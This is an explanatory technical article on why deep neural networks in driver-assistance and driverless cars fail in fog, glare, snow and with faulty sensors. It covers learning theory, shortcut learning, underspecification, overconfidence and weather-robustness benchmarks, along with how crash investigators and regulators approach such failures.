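# Failures of deep networks in rare weather and with faulty sensor readings, and why their causes are hard to establish

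## Unfamiliar inputs, sensors and the questions an investigation asks

A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Driver-assistance systems and driverless taxis use such networks to find vehicles, people and lane markings in sensor readings. The networks mostly do this well in conditions that resemble their examples, but they sometimes fail in fog or glare, on flooded roads, or when a sensor is faulty. Sometimes the output shows no sign of trouble, and investigators often cannot show why the network failed. Knowing how a network learns helps explain both difficulties.

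### Fitting a network to examples

A network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. A network that detects objects in camera images takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "car", and a confidence score, which people often read as the probability that the label is right.

The weights start out random and the output is worthless. Engineers then run the network on images in which people have already marked the correct answers. A formula called the loss turns the gap between output and correct answer into a single number, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the collection, the average loss over all *n* examples is small:

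R(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the network, x an input, y its correct answer and L the loss. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. Because it minimises an average, a condition counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If one image in a thousand shows fog, a network can get every foggy image wrong and still be right on 99.9% of images.

The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training examples came from, together with their relative frequencies. The usual theory assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution. A difference between the training inputs and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, says that this assumption is routinely violated in practice and that empirical risk minimisation does not account for the shift. An input that is very unlikely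 under the training distribution, or absent from it, is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

An OOD input is different from a hard one. Networks often miss a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van at dusk, but city driving produces thousands of such scenes. They appear in both the training and test images, so engineers know roughly how often the network gets them wrong. Engineers have no such figure for OOD inputs, though the network may well handle them correctly. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training data. A snow-covered street is OOD for a network whose examples all came from Arizona, but ordinary for one whose examples came from Finland. The boundary is also imprecise, because "very unlikely" is a matter of degree.

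Researchers sort shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct answers stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A semantic shift introduces kinds of object that the training labels did not cover, such as the kangaroo in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). Bad weather and faulty sensors mostly cause covariate shift, because the correct label for an object, such as a van in fog, stays the same.

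Papers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD inputs, applies the term only to new classes. It counts a familiar class in strange lighting as in-distribution because a classifier should handle it. A detector that scores well under that definition may never have been tested on fog. For studying weather failures, it is more useful to define OOD broadly enough to include familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions.

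### From sensor to brakes

*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes the traditional sequence of steps from sensing to driving. Perception software turns sensor readings into a description of which objects are around the car, where they are, how they are moving, and where the car itself is. Planning software picks a route and then a path that avoids the objects in that description. Control software converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

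An error early in this sequence carries through to the later stages. If perception misses a stopped car, even a planner that works correctly can plan a path through it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light, a small perception error that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

Many newer systems merge the steps into an end-to-end design, in which training adjusts the whole calculation from sensor input to driving plan together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives versions 12 to 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives under human supervision, as an example of the move to this design. One reason for the move is that separate modules can be optimised for the wrong targets. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), perception modules may be optimised for detection scores that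 have little to do with good planning. The same survey cautions that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term and that the systems still have internal structure.

A modular system produces an explicit list of objects that it can log, so an investigator can later check whether the stopped car was on the list. A pure end-to-end system may not produce such a list. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a design between the two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network component that fuses camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and other features, another that generates trajectories, and a separate layer that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents that layer as the answer to the "black box" problem of pure end-to-end driving. Waymo is defending its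 own product, and the check helps only if it has correct information about what is on the road.

Two safeguards supplement the sequence. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather in which a system is meant to work. Zhang and colleagues mention a shuttle at the University of Michigan with a simple weather limit: it stopped running whenever its wipers had to work continuously. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during the drive whether the input or the network's state is still trustworthy. It can warn the driver, slow the car or hand over control.

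### What weather does to the sensors

A camera measures light that arrives from the scene. Fog does two things to that light, and Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use a standard optical model to simulate both. The brightness I that reaches a pixel is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance and β a measure of the fog's density. As distance grows, t falls towards zero and the object's own light gives way to uniform grey. Visibility is conventionally the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast.

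Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The light crosses the fog twice, so the signal returning from an object at range R is weakened by a factor of exp(−2αR), where α plays the same role as β. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, an object 50 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast for a camera, while its lidar return drops to 0.25% of its clear-air strength. Fog also reflects laser light back to the sensor. If that reflection is stronger than the weakened return from the object, the lidar records a point in mid-air, closer than the object.

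Radar uses radio waves of about 4 millimetres' length. Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres, and waves that much longer than the droplets pass almost unaffected. The price is coarse resolution: Zhang and colleagues note radar's weakness at recognising pedestrians and at judging the shape and size of objects. Their survey grades each sensor's trouble from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detection or outright failure):

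| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm per hour) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dense smoke or mist (visibility under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Snow | 2–3 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt over the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The scale is loose because a grade of 3 can mean either that perception errors occur up to 30% of the time or that up to 30% of the pixels or lidar points are bad. The grades are useful for ranking the sensors but for little else.

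Some of the worst effects happen on the sensor's surface. A single drop on the lens can disable a camera, according to Zhang and colleagues, and one test with an even layer of dust on a laser scanner (lidar) cut its maximum range by 75%. *RADIATE* (2020), a collection of radar recordings in bad weather, reports that heavy snowfall could block the sensors within three minutes. Dust in the air also affects lidar, which detects the particles and misses the obstacles behind them, as *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports from earlier recordings.

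Low sun is mainly a problem for cameras. Glare overexposes the image, and beyond a certain brightness, a pixel records its maximum value whatever is in front of it. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) distinguishes a direct influence, when a low sun shines straight into the camera, from an indirect one, which can make lane boundaries and road markings in the overexposed region impossible to detect.

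Aircraft air-data probes can fail in a similar way. A pitot tube faces the airflow and measures its pressure; subtracting the pressure of the surrounding air gives the airspeed. Ice can block the opening while the electronics keep working. If the tube's drain hole stays open, the pressure leaks away and the indicated speed falls towards zero. If ice also seals the drain, the trapped pressure stays constant and the indicated speed changes with altitude instead of with speed. The software behind these probes is usually conventional and not a trained network, but it can also receive a wrong number in the normal format.

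### Three meanings of "rare"

People call all of these conditions rare, and the word covers three different situations.

In the winter of 2024–25, New Orleans had what Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) calls once-in-100-year snow. Nobody can collect many real examples of weather that rare, so Waymo uses simulation for such cases.

Other conditions are common on the road and rare in the training data. Fog is the clearest example. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation" in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reports in *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* that crashes in low visibility from fog, smoke, dust and blowing snow averaged 32,871 a year between 2019 and 2023 and killed an average of 488 people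 a year. They made up 4% of all weather-related crashes and 13% of the deaths. These figures cover crashes that happened in low visibility, whether or not the low visibility caused them.

Public driving datasets, by contrast, contain little fog. *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tabulates the weather in five of them. Fog accounts for 2.1% of the Zenseact dataset and 0.1% of BDD100K, which has 70,000 training images and so on the order of a hundred with fog. The table lists no fog for KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo Open. *RADIATE* attributes the shortage to fog being infrequent in most places and its timing and thickness being hard to predict, so the team recorded fog when they happened upon it. This is compatible with NHTSA's "relatively common", because a fleet of millions of cars drives through fog somewhere every day, while a research team with one car may wait weeks.

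Tesla's and Waymo's own collections are much larger and mostly unpublished, so we can't tell from the shares in public datasets how much fog data either company has. For snow, Waymo reports "tens of thousands of miles", compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Snow would then make up less than 0.1% of the total, though the two figures may not be comparable.

Finally, a condition can exceed what the sensor can measure. If glare drives every pixel in a patch of the image to its maximum, the patch is identical whether or not a van is there. No network can use that patch to tell the two scenes apart, however many glare images it was trained on. More examples help when fog is scarce in the training data, but saturated pixels require different exposure, another kind of sensor, or a monitor that recognises the loss and reacts to it. NHTSA's letter makes a related distinction by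 defining reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear". Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

### A car drives into low sun

An invented case shows how these things combine. On a clear winter afternoon, a car travels west with its driver-assistance system steering and controlling the speed. The driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The sun is just above the horizon, straight ahead. A vehicle has stopped in the lane, but the car's network does not report it. The runtime monitor, which is meant to detect when the camera image has become unreliable, gives no warning. The driver does not brake, and the car hits the stopped vehicle.

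The weather in this case is common, but images of a stopped vehicle in low sun may have been scarce in the training data. Alternatively, the pixels may have saturated, so that the image no longer contained the vehicle. The collision would look the same in either case. The network's miss was also not the only failure, since a timely warning or braking by the driver might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

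### Who investigates, and what they ask

Three kinds of inquiry may follow such a crash, and they ask different things of the same facts.

The purpose of a safety investigation is to find out what caused a particular accident and how to prevent another. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the Board establishes the facts and circumstances, determines "one or more probable causes" and issues recommendations. It does not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. The Board may bring in the manufacturer's technical staff, but not its lawyers, and the Board alone determines the probable cause. For the low-sun crash, the engineers who know the network best might therefore help to read its records. The Board could name the missed detection, the silent monitor and the driver's inaction together as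 probable causes.

A defect investigation covers a whole population of vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency weighs the frequency and severity of a possible defect. If it finds a trend, it may investigate whether the defect poses an unreasonable safety risk that may warrant a recall, but no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and the deeper engineering analysis within 18 months. It can also choose which part of the system to examine. Its current Tesla inquiry concerns an alleged failure of the runtime monitor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Investigators of the low-sun car could likewise focus on the missing warning, and a pattern across many crashes could make up for gaps in the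 account of any one crash.

In a civil claim, the question is whether a particular defendant must pay for one person's loss. The occupants of the stationary vehicle might sue the driver, the manufacturer or both. The law varies by country and state, but broadly they would have to show that the defendant was careless or the product defective, and that this caused their injuries. Claimants usually have a single crash to argue from, and the manufacturer holds much of the evidence about the network.

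## Theory: why good test results do not settle behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Before a network goes into a car, its engineers run it on a test set, a collection of images with known answers that they kept out of training. Statistical learning theory gives a precise account of what a good score is worth. Suppose the test images are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the network will meet on the road, and suppose nobody used them to choose or adjust the network. Then, with 95% confidence,

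true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of test images. With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The formula, a form of Hoeffding's inequality, holds for any network, and nobody needs to understand how the network works in order to use it.

A small test error guarantees performance only on new samples from exactly the distribution that supplied the test set. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) call this guarantee narrow for that reason in *Accuracy on the Line*.

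### Two calculations about fog

The guarantee also applies to an average, and a rare condition barely affects that average or the training loss. If one in 10,000 of a network's frames shows fog, failing on all the foggy frames lowers average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 images could not reveal a drop that small, because its margin of error, 1.2 points, is more than 100 times larger. There is also a 37% chance that the test set contains no fog. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes high averages that hide poor results on subgroups in other areas of machine learning.

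A separate test in fog needs many encounters to show that failures are rare. Suppose a car drives through fog on 30 independent occasions and its network makes no serious error. If the true failure rate per encounter is p, the chance of 30 clean passes is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so the test cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, a network that fails in almost one fog encounter in ten. The rule of three approximates the upper bound on the failure rate as 3/n after n passes and no failures. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean passes, and below 1 in 10,000 about 30,000.

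The encounters with fog have to be separate. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 18,000 frames in ten minutes of fog, but they all show the same fog on the same road, so they count as closer to one encounter than to 18,000. The encounters also have to resemble the fog the car will meet later. Thirty passes through thin morning mist are weak evidence of how the network will behave in dense fog at night. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the manufacturer retrains the network.

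### A bound for shifted inputs

Theorists have tried to extend the guarantee to inputs from a different distribution. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether an image contains a vehicle, with a source domain S that supplies the training data and a target domain T where the classifier goes to work. Here S can stand for clear weather and T for fog. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h of a given kind satisfies

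ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d̂ + 4·√[(2d·log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate in fog, which is the unknown, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in clear weather.
- d̂ is the estimated divergence between the two domains. Take any two classifiers of the given kind and compare how often they disagree on clear images with how often they disagree on foggy ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any such pair produces, so it lies between 0 and 2.
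- The square root allows for the fact that researchers estimate the divergence from a finite sample of m′ unlabelled images from each domain. The d inside it is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this kind of classifier is. In deep networks it tends to grow with the number of weights.
- λ is the lowest combined error, clear weather plus fog, that any single classifier of this kind could achieve.

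The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves λ, which the paper calls the ideal joint hypothesis. In fog, h can be wrong only where the ideal classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in fog exceeds their rate in clear weather by at most half the divergence. In clear weather, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the three error rates and half the divergence gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

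The bound rarely gives a useful number for a deep network in fog. Ben-David and colleagues show that a divergence of this type can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimated divergence. Foggy images are easy to tell from clear ones, so the estimated divergence is large. If some pair of classifiers disagrees on every foggy image and on no clear one, the divergence reaches its maximum of 2. The bound includes half the divergence, which is then 1, so it allows an error rate of 100%.

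The square-root term, which allows for sampling, is worse. With a VC dimension of 10 million, which is modest for a modern network, and a million images from each domain, it comes to about 68, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 900 billion images from each domain. The divergence is also hard to estimate in practice because, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out, its definition involves a worst case over all pairs of classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best separating classifier exactly is intractable for most useful kinds of classifier.

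Nobody can calculate λ without labelled images from the fog, and an engineer with enough of those could measure the error in fog directly. Ben-David and colleagues accept that their bound is relative to λ, because they make no assumption about how the two domains are related. If glare has saturated the pixels that would have shown a vehicle, λ is large and no classifier does well. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that when λ is large, even a divergence of zero may not ensure low error in the new domain.

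The bound is still useful because it identifies what has to be true for good clear-weather results to carry over. But it is a loose upper limit on error, so a network may do very well in fog even when the bound is high enough to allow for total failure. The theory therefore does not predict that networks fail under shift, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Shortcuts

One reason networks fail on unfamiliar inputs is that they learn shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ from it. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom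 right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position.

At least three rules would have solved the training task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three would also pass an ordinary test set, so the test cannot show which one the network learned. Nothing in the training data favours shape, the rule a person would choose. The network used position because of its design. It was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel position. A convolutional network, which applies the same calculation everywhere in the image, could not have used position as a shortcut.

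Geirhos and colleagues also collect examples from real images. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail on cows on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

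A driving network could fail in the same way. If nearly every vehicle in its training images has a dark shadow beneath it, the network might learn to rely on the shadow, score well on the test set, and miss vehicles in fog, where shadows disappear. This example is invented, and only an experiment on a particular network could show whether it uses such a rule.

A model can take shortcuts even when the proper solution is easy to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analysed simple linear classifiers on tasks so easy that they would be expected to succeed, and found that they still relied on the misleading feature. It traced this to the way a chance association skews the training data. Shortcuts occur in audio as well as images. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested audio classifiers that learn a new class of sound from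 one or five examples. Their accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when the test paired each sound with background noise typical of a different class.

Several training methods try to remove shortcuts by comparing data from different settings and penalising any rule that works in only some of them. For this to work, the shortcut's reliability must differ between settings. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) examined one well-known method, invariant risk minimisation, on text classification and found that it behaved like ordinary training when the misleading association was equally strong in both training settings. Similarly, if every vehicle in every training city has a shadow, comparing cities will not stop a model from relying on shadows to detect vehicles.

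Methods designed to help networks generalise to unfamiliar domains also proved less effective than they first appeared. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under equal conditions and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods.

### Equal scores, different networks

Networks trained on the same data often take different shortcuts, so engineers cannot simply find the shortcuts once and guard against them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. Which network it produces depends on incidental details such as the random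 numbers that set the starting weights.

They illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model that has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so case counts from those weeks determine only this difference, not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first and about 12% in the second. In the researchers' own simulations, the peaks of some forecasts that fitted the same early data differed by orders of magnitude.

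Their main image experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differing only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times with different random choices. They then ran stress tests on all 80 networks, using ImageNet photographs with strong artificial corruptions and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets, in percentage points.

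| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Networks with almost identical scores on ordinary images differed by more than ten times as much on some corruptions. Their scores on ordinary images were of little or no use for predicting which would do better on corrupted ones. The networks also disagreed more about individual photographs. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 24.5% of ordinary images from the classes that ObjectNet covers, and for 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet itself.

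These networks are old and the corruptions are severe, so the accuracies are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between the ResNet-50 copies were also small compared with the accuracy they all lost on pixelated images. The average loss was 56 points, and changing the seed typically moved the result by two or three, so an engineer could have estimated the average loss well by testing a single copy.

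Underspecification may matter less in tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) retrained and retuned five types of model on three tabular datasets with new random seeds, and found minimal variation in performance. Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, on networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs, is more relevant to sensors. Ten networks differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had nearly the same relation between confidence score and actual correctness on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different relations on the new type. A confidence score that engineers have checked on one camera may therefore correspond to a different chance of being correct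 on another.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network can become more confident as inputs become stranger. These networks are built from weighted sums and ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

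If we multiply all the values of an input x by a growing factor α, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, each class's score follows a straight line as α increases, and the class whose line has the largest slope pulls further and further ahead. Softmax, the usual formula for confidence, depends on the gaps between scores. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. As the lead grows without limit, confidence approaches 100%, even if the input resembles nothing the network was trained on.

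The theorem applies to networks built from ReLUs or similar piecewise linear operations, including the convolutional and pooling layers that image networks use. It also requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which ordinary training practically ensures. The result holds for almost every starting input, but only if the input can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

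In their experiments, they scaled images of random noise until the networks were 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the scaled values back into the valid range for an image, the network still gave 99.9% of these images a confidence above 95%. Without scaling, the same network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on noise. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images but still too high, given that neither house numbers nor noise belonged to any of its ten classes.

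So the theorem is weak evidence about fog, which pulls pixel values towards a uniform grey instead of multiplying them. It applies more closely to a faulty sensor that sends a number far outside its normal range to a network that does not limit its inputs. Engineers can prevent that failure by checking the range first. They can also change the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class, designed so that confidence in the original classes provably cannot grow arbitrarily high far from the data. Hein and colleagues had already shown that training on noise images sharply reduces confidence on noise. Experiments are needed to show whether methods like these recognise realistic unfamiliar inputs, and later work has developed many detectors for such inputs.

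### Does scale remove the problem?

Much of this work used small networks and small datasets. One could reasonably object that shortcuts will stop working when the data is far more varied, so larger networks trained on such data will learn the intended rules and make fewer errors of every kind, including in unusual conditions.

Miller and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They tested more than 3,000 trained models, from simple classical methods to the strongest image networks of the time, on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution. For 790 models tested on CIFAR-10 photographs with and without artificial fog, a straight line relating the two accuracies, plotted on a suitable scale, accounted for 99% of the variation in fog accuracy. Models with more training data or longer training moved along the same line. For satellite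 images from later years, the figure was 98%. If this holds generally, improving a network on ordinary images also improves it in fog by a predictable amount. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not imply such regularity.

This fits the earlier results better than it may appear. The 790 models ranged from poor to excellent, and over that range ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on unfamiliar inputs very well. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 all had almost the same ordinary accuracy, so it could not be used to predict which would do better on those inputs. BiT also supports part of the objection. It is larger and was trained on far more images, and it scored 55.5% on pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But its copies still differed from one another, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

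Even where accuracy under shift rose in line with ordinary accuracy, it was often well below it, so a model could improve on both and still have a substantial gap between them. Some shifts, including random noise added to the pixels, produced no clear line. The most troubling exception was tumour detection in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one, and prior training on ImageNet did not make the relation any tighter. The main limitation is that finding out whether a line exists, and where it runs, requires labelled images from the shifted condition. These can be collected for fog, though at some expense, but not for a condition that nobody has thought of.

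More recent work offers similar but incomplete evidence. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), reviewing earlier benchmarks, notes that even methods that excelled on artificial shifts still had substantial losses on ten real-world datasets, which is a reason for caution about the artificial fog result. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images after very broad pretraining, and further trained two of them, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion weights and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion, on examples of misleading associations. The more kinds of association this training included, the better both models did on kinds they had not seen. However, their accuracy on ordinary examples fell, and the paper suggests that they may previously have used shortcuts to do well on those examples.

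Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and neither drives a car. No experiment here tests a network trained on a manufacturer's own fleet data. A company that adds a million varied fog images to its training set will probably improve its network's performance in fog, and fog will then no longer be out-of-distribution. Scale therefore reduces the problem and moves it towards rarer conditions. There is no good evidence that scale has removed the problem, and it cannot help where the sensor has lost the information.

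### Which input fails, and how often

People often call the failures of deep networks unpredictable. They may mean that nobody can predict which inputs a network will fail on, or that nobody can predict how often it will fail. The evidence for these two claims is different.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The networks differed greatly in which test images they misclassified. For example, 64% of them misclassified one image and 39% misclassified another, and the two errors were statistically independent. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, and Jordan's analysis implies that on an unlimited supply of similar images it would typically vary by only about 0.03 percentage points from one network to the next. It is therefore easy to predict how often a network will fail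 on familiar inputs, but hard to predict which ones it will fail on.

Jordan found that when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, this stability breaks down and the error rate itself varies noticeably between runs. The same effect appears with the retinal photographs. An engineer can still measure the rate for one finished network in one known condition, within the limits of the rule of three, but not for a condition that nobody has sampled. The measured rate applies only to that network and that condition, and a retrained copy with the same ordinary test score may have a different rate.

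A finished network, with its weights fixed, still gives the same output for the same input, apart from small numerical differences between computers. If the manufacturer had tested the network on the exact image from the low-sun crash beforehand, it would have seen the network miss the stopped vehicle. If the company now retrained the network with a different random seed, the new copy might well detect the vehicle, but that alone would not show that the original training was flawed.

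## Experiments with bad weather and faulty sensors

Theory does not settle whether a given network fails in fog, so researchers have to test it. They can take an ordinary photograph, add fog by computer and run the network on both versions. Only the fog differs, so it must cause any change in the output, but artificial fog may not resemble real fog. Photographs taken in real fog avoid this problem, but they usually differ from the clear-weather photographs in roads and traffic as well, and often in the camera used, and each of these differences can change the result.

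### Artificial weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern for artificial tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their collection, ImageNet-C, contains ImageNet photographs with 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, each at five strengths. D'Amour and colleagues used it to compare their 50 copies of ResNet-50. Accuracy on clean photographs had risen greatly between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the ResNets of a few years later, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness relative to clean accuracy had hardly changed.

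*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested object detectors on images with the same kinds of damage, including street scenes. Standard detectors kept only 30–60% of their original performance.

The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloudy pattern that does not depend on distance. It can cover a nearby car as thickly as a house at the end of the street, whereas real fog hides distant things first. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2018) corrected this in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*. They added fog to images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded with paired cameras, which let them estimate the distance to the object at each pixel. They used the same optical formula as *FogDrive*, in which β measures the fog's density.

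The result, Foggy Cityscapes, comes in three fog densities, with β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. In the densest version, 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera. If a dark car at that distance has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 100, the difference between them shrinks from 60 to 22, and both move towards the grey of the fog.

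Because only β changes, an experimenter can measure how errors grow with fog density in the same scene. But the formula assumes uniform fog in daylight. It leaves out drifting patches, headlight glare, drops on the lens and wet road surfaces, and mistakes in the estimated distances put the wrong amount of fog on some objects. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore collected 101 photographs of real fog. Training on the artificial fog improved results on these photographs, so the simulation captures at least part of what makes fog difficult.

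### Detectors trained only on clear days

Real test sets remain small. DAWN (2020) has 1,000 photographs, divided among fog, snow, rain and sandstorms. ACDC (2021), recorded in Switzerland, has 4,006, divided almost equally among fog, rain, snow and night. It also includes a photograph of the same place in clear conditions for each image.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, all taken in clear daytime weather, and then tested them unchanged on ACDC. Three of the detectors are versions of YOLO, a fast design that predicts all its boxes in one pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first picks out promising regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which is built around a transformer, the type of network also used in language models.

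The study scores each detector by mean average precision. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. For each class, average precision combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, over a range of confidence thresholds. The mean gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight. The table shows each detector's score in clear weather, out of 100, and the percentage of that score it lost in other conditions.

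| Detector | Clear score | Fog loss | Rain loss | Snow loss | Night loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector lost at least half its score at night, but fog caused almost no loss. The study reports "consistent degradation", but its formula for the drop in score records any gain as zero. Three of the five detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, and Faster R-CNN rose from 55.9 to 60.0.

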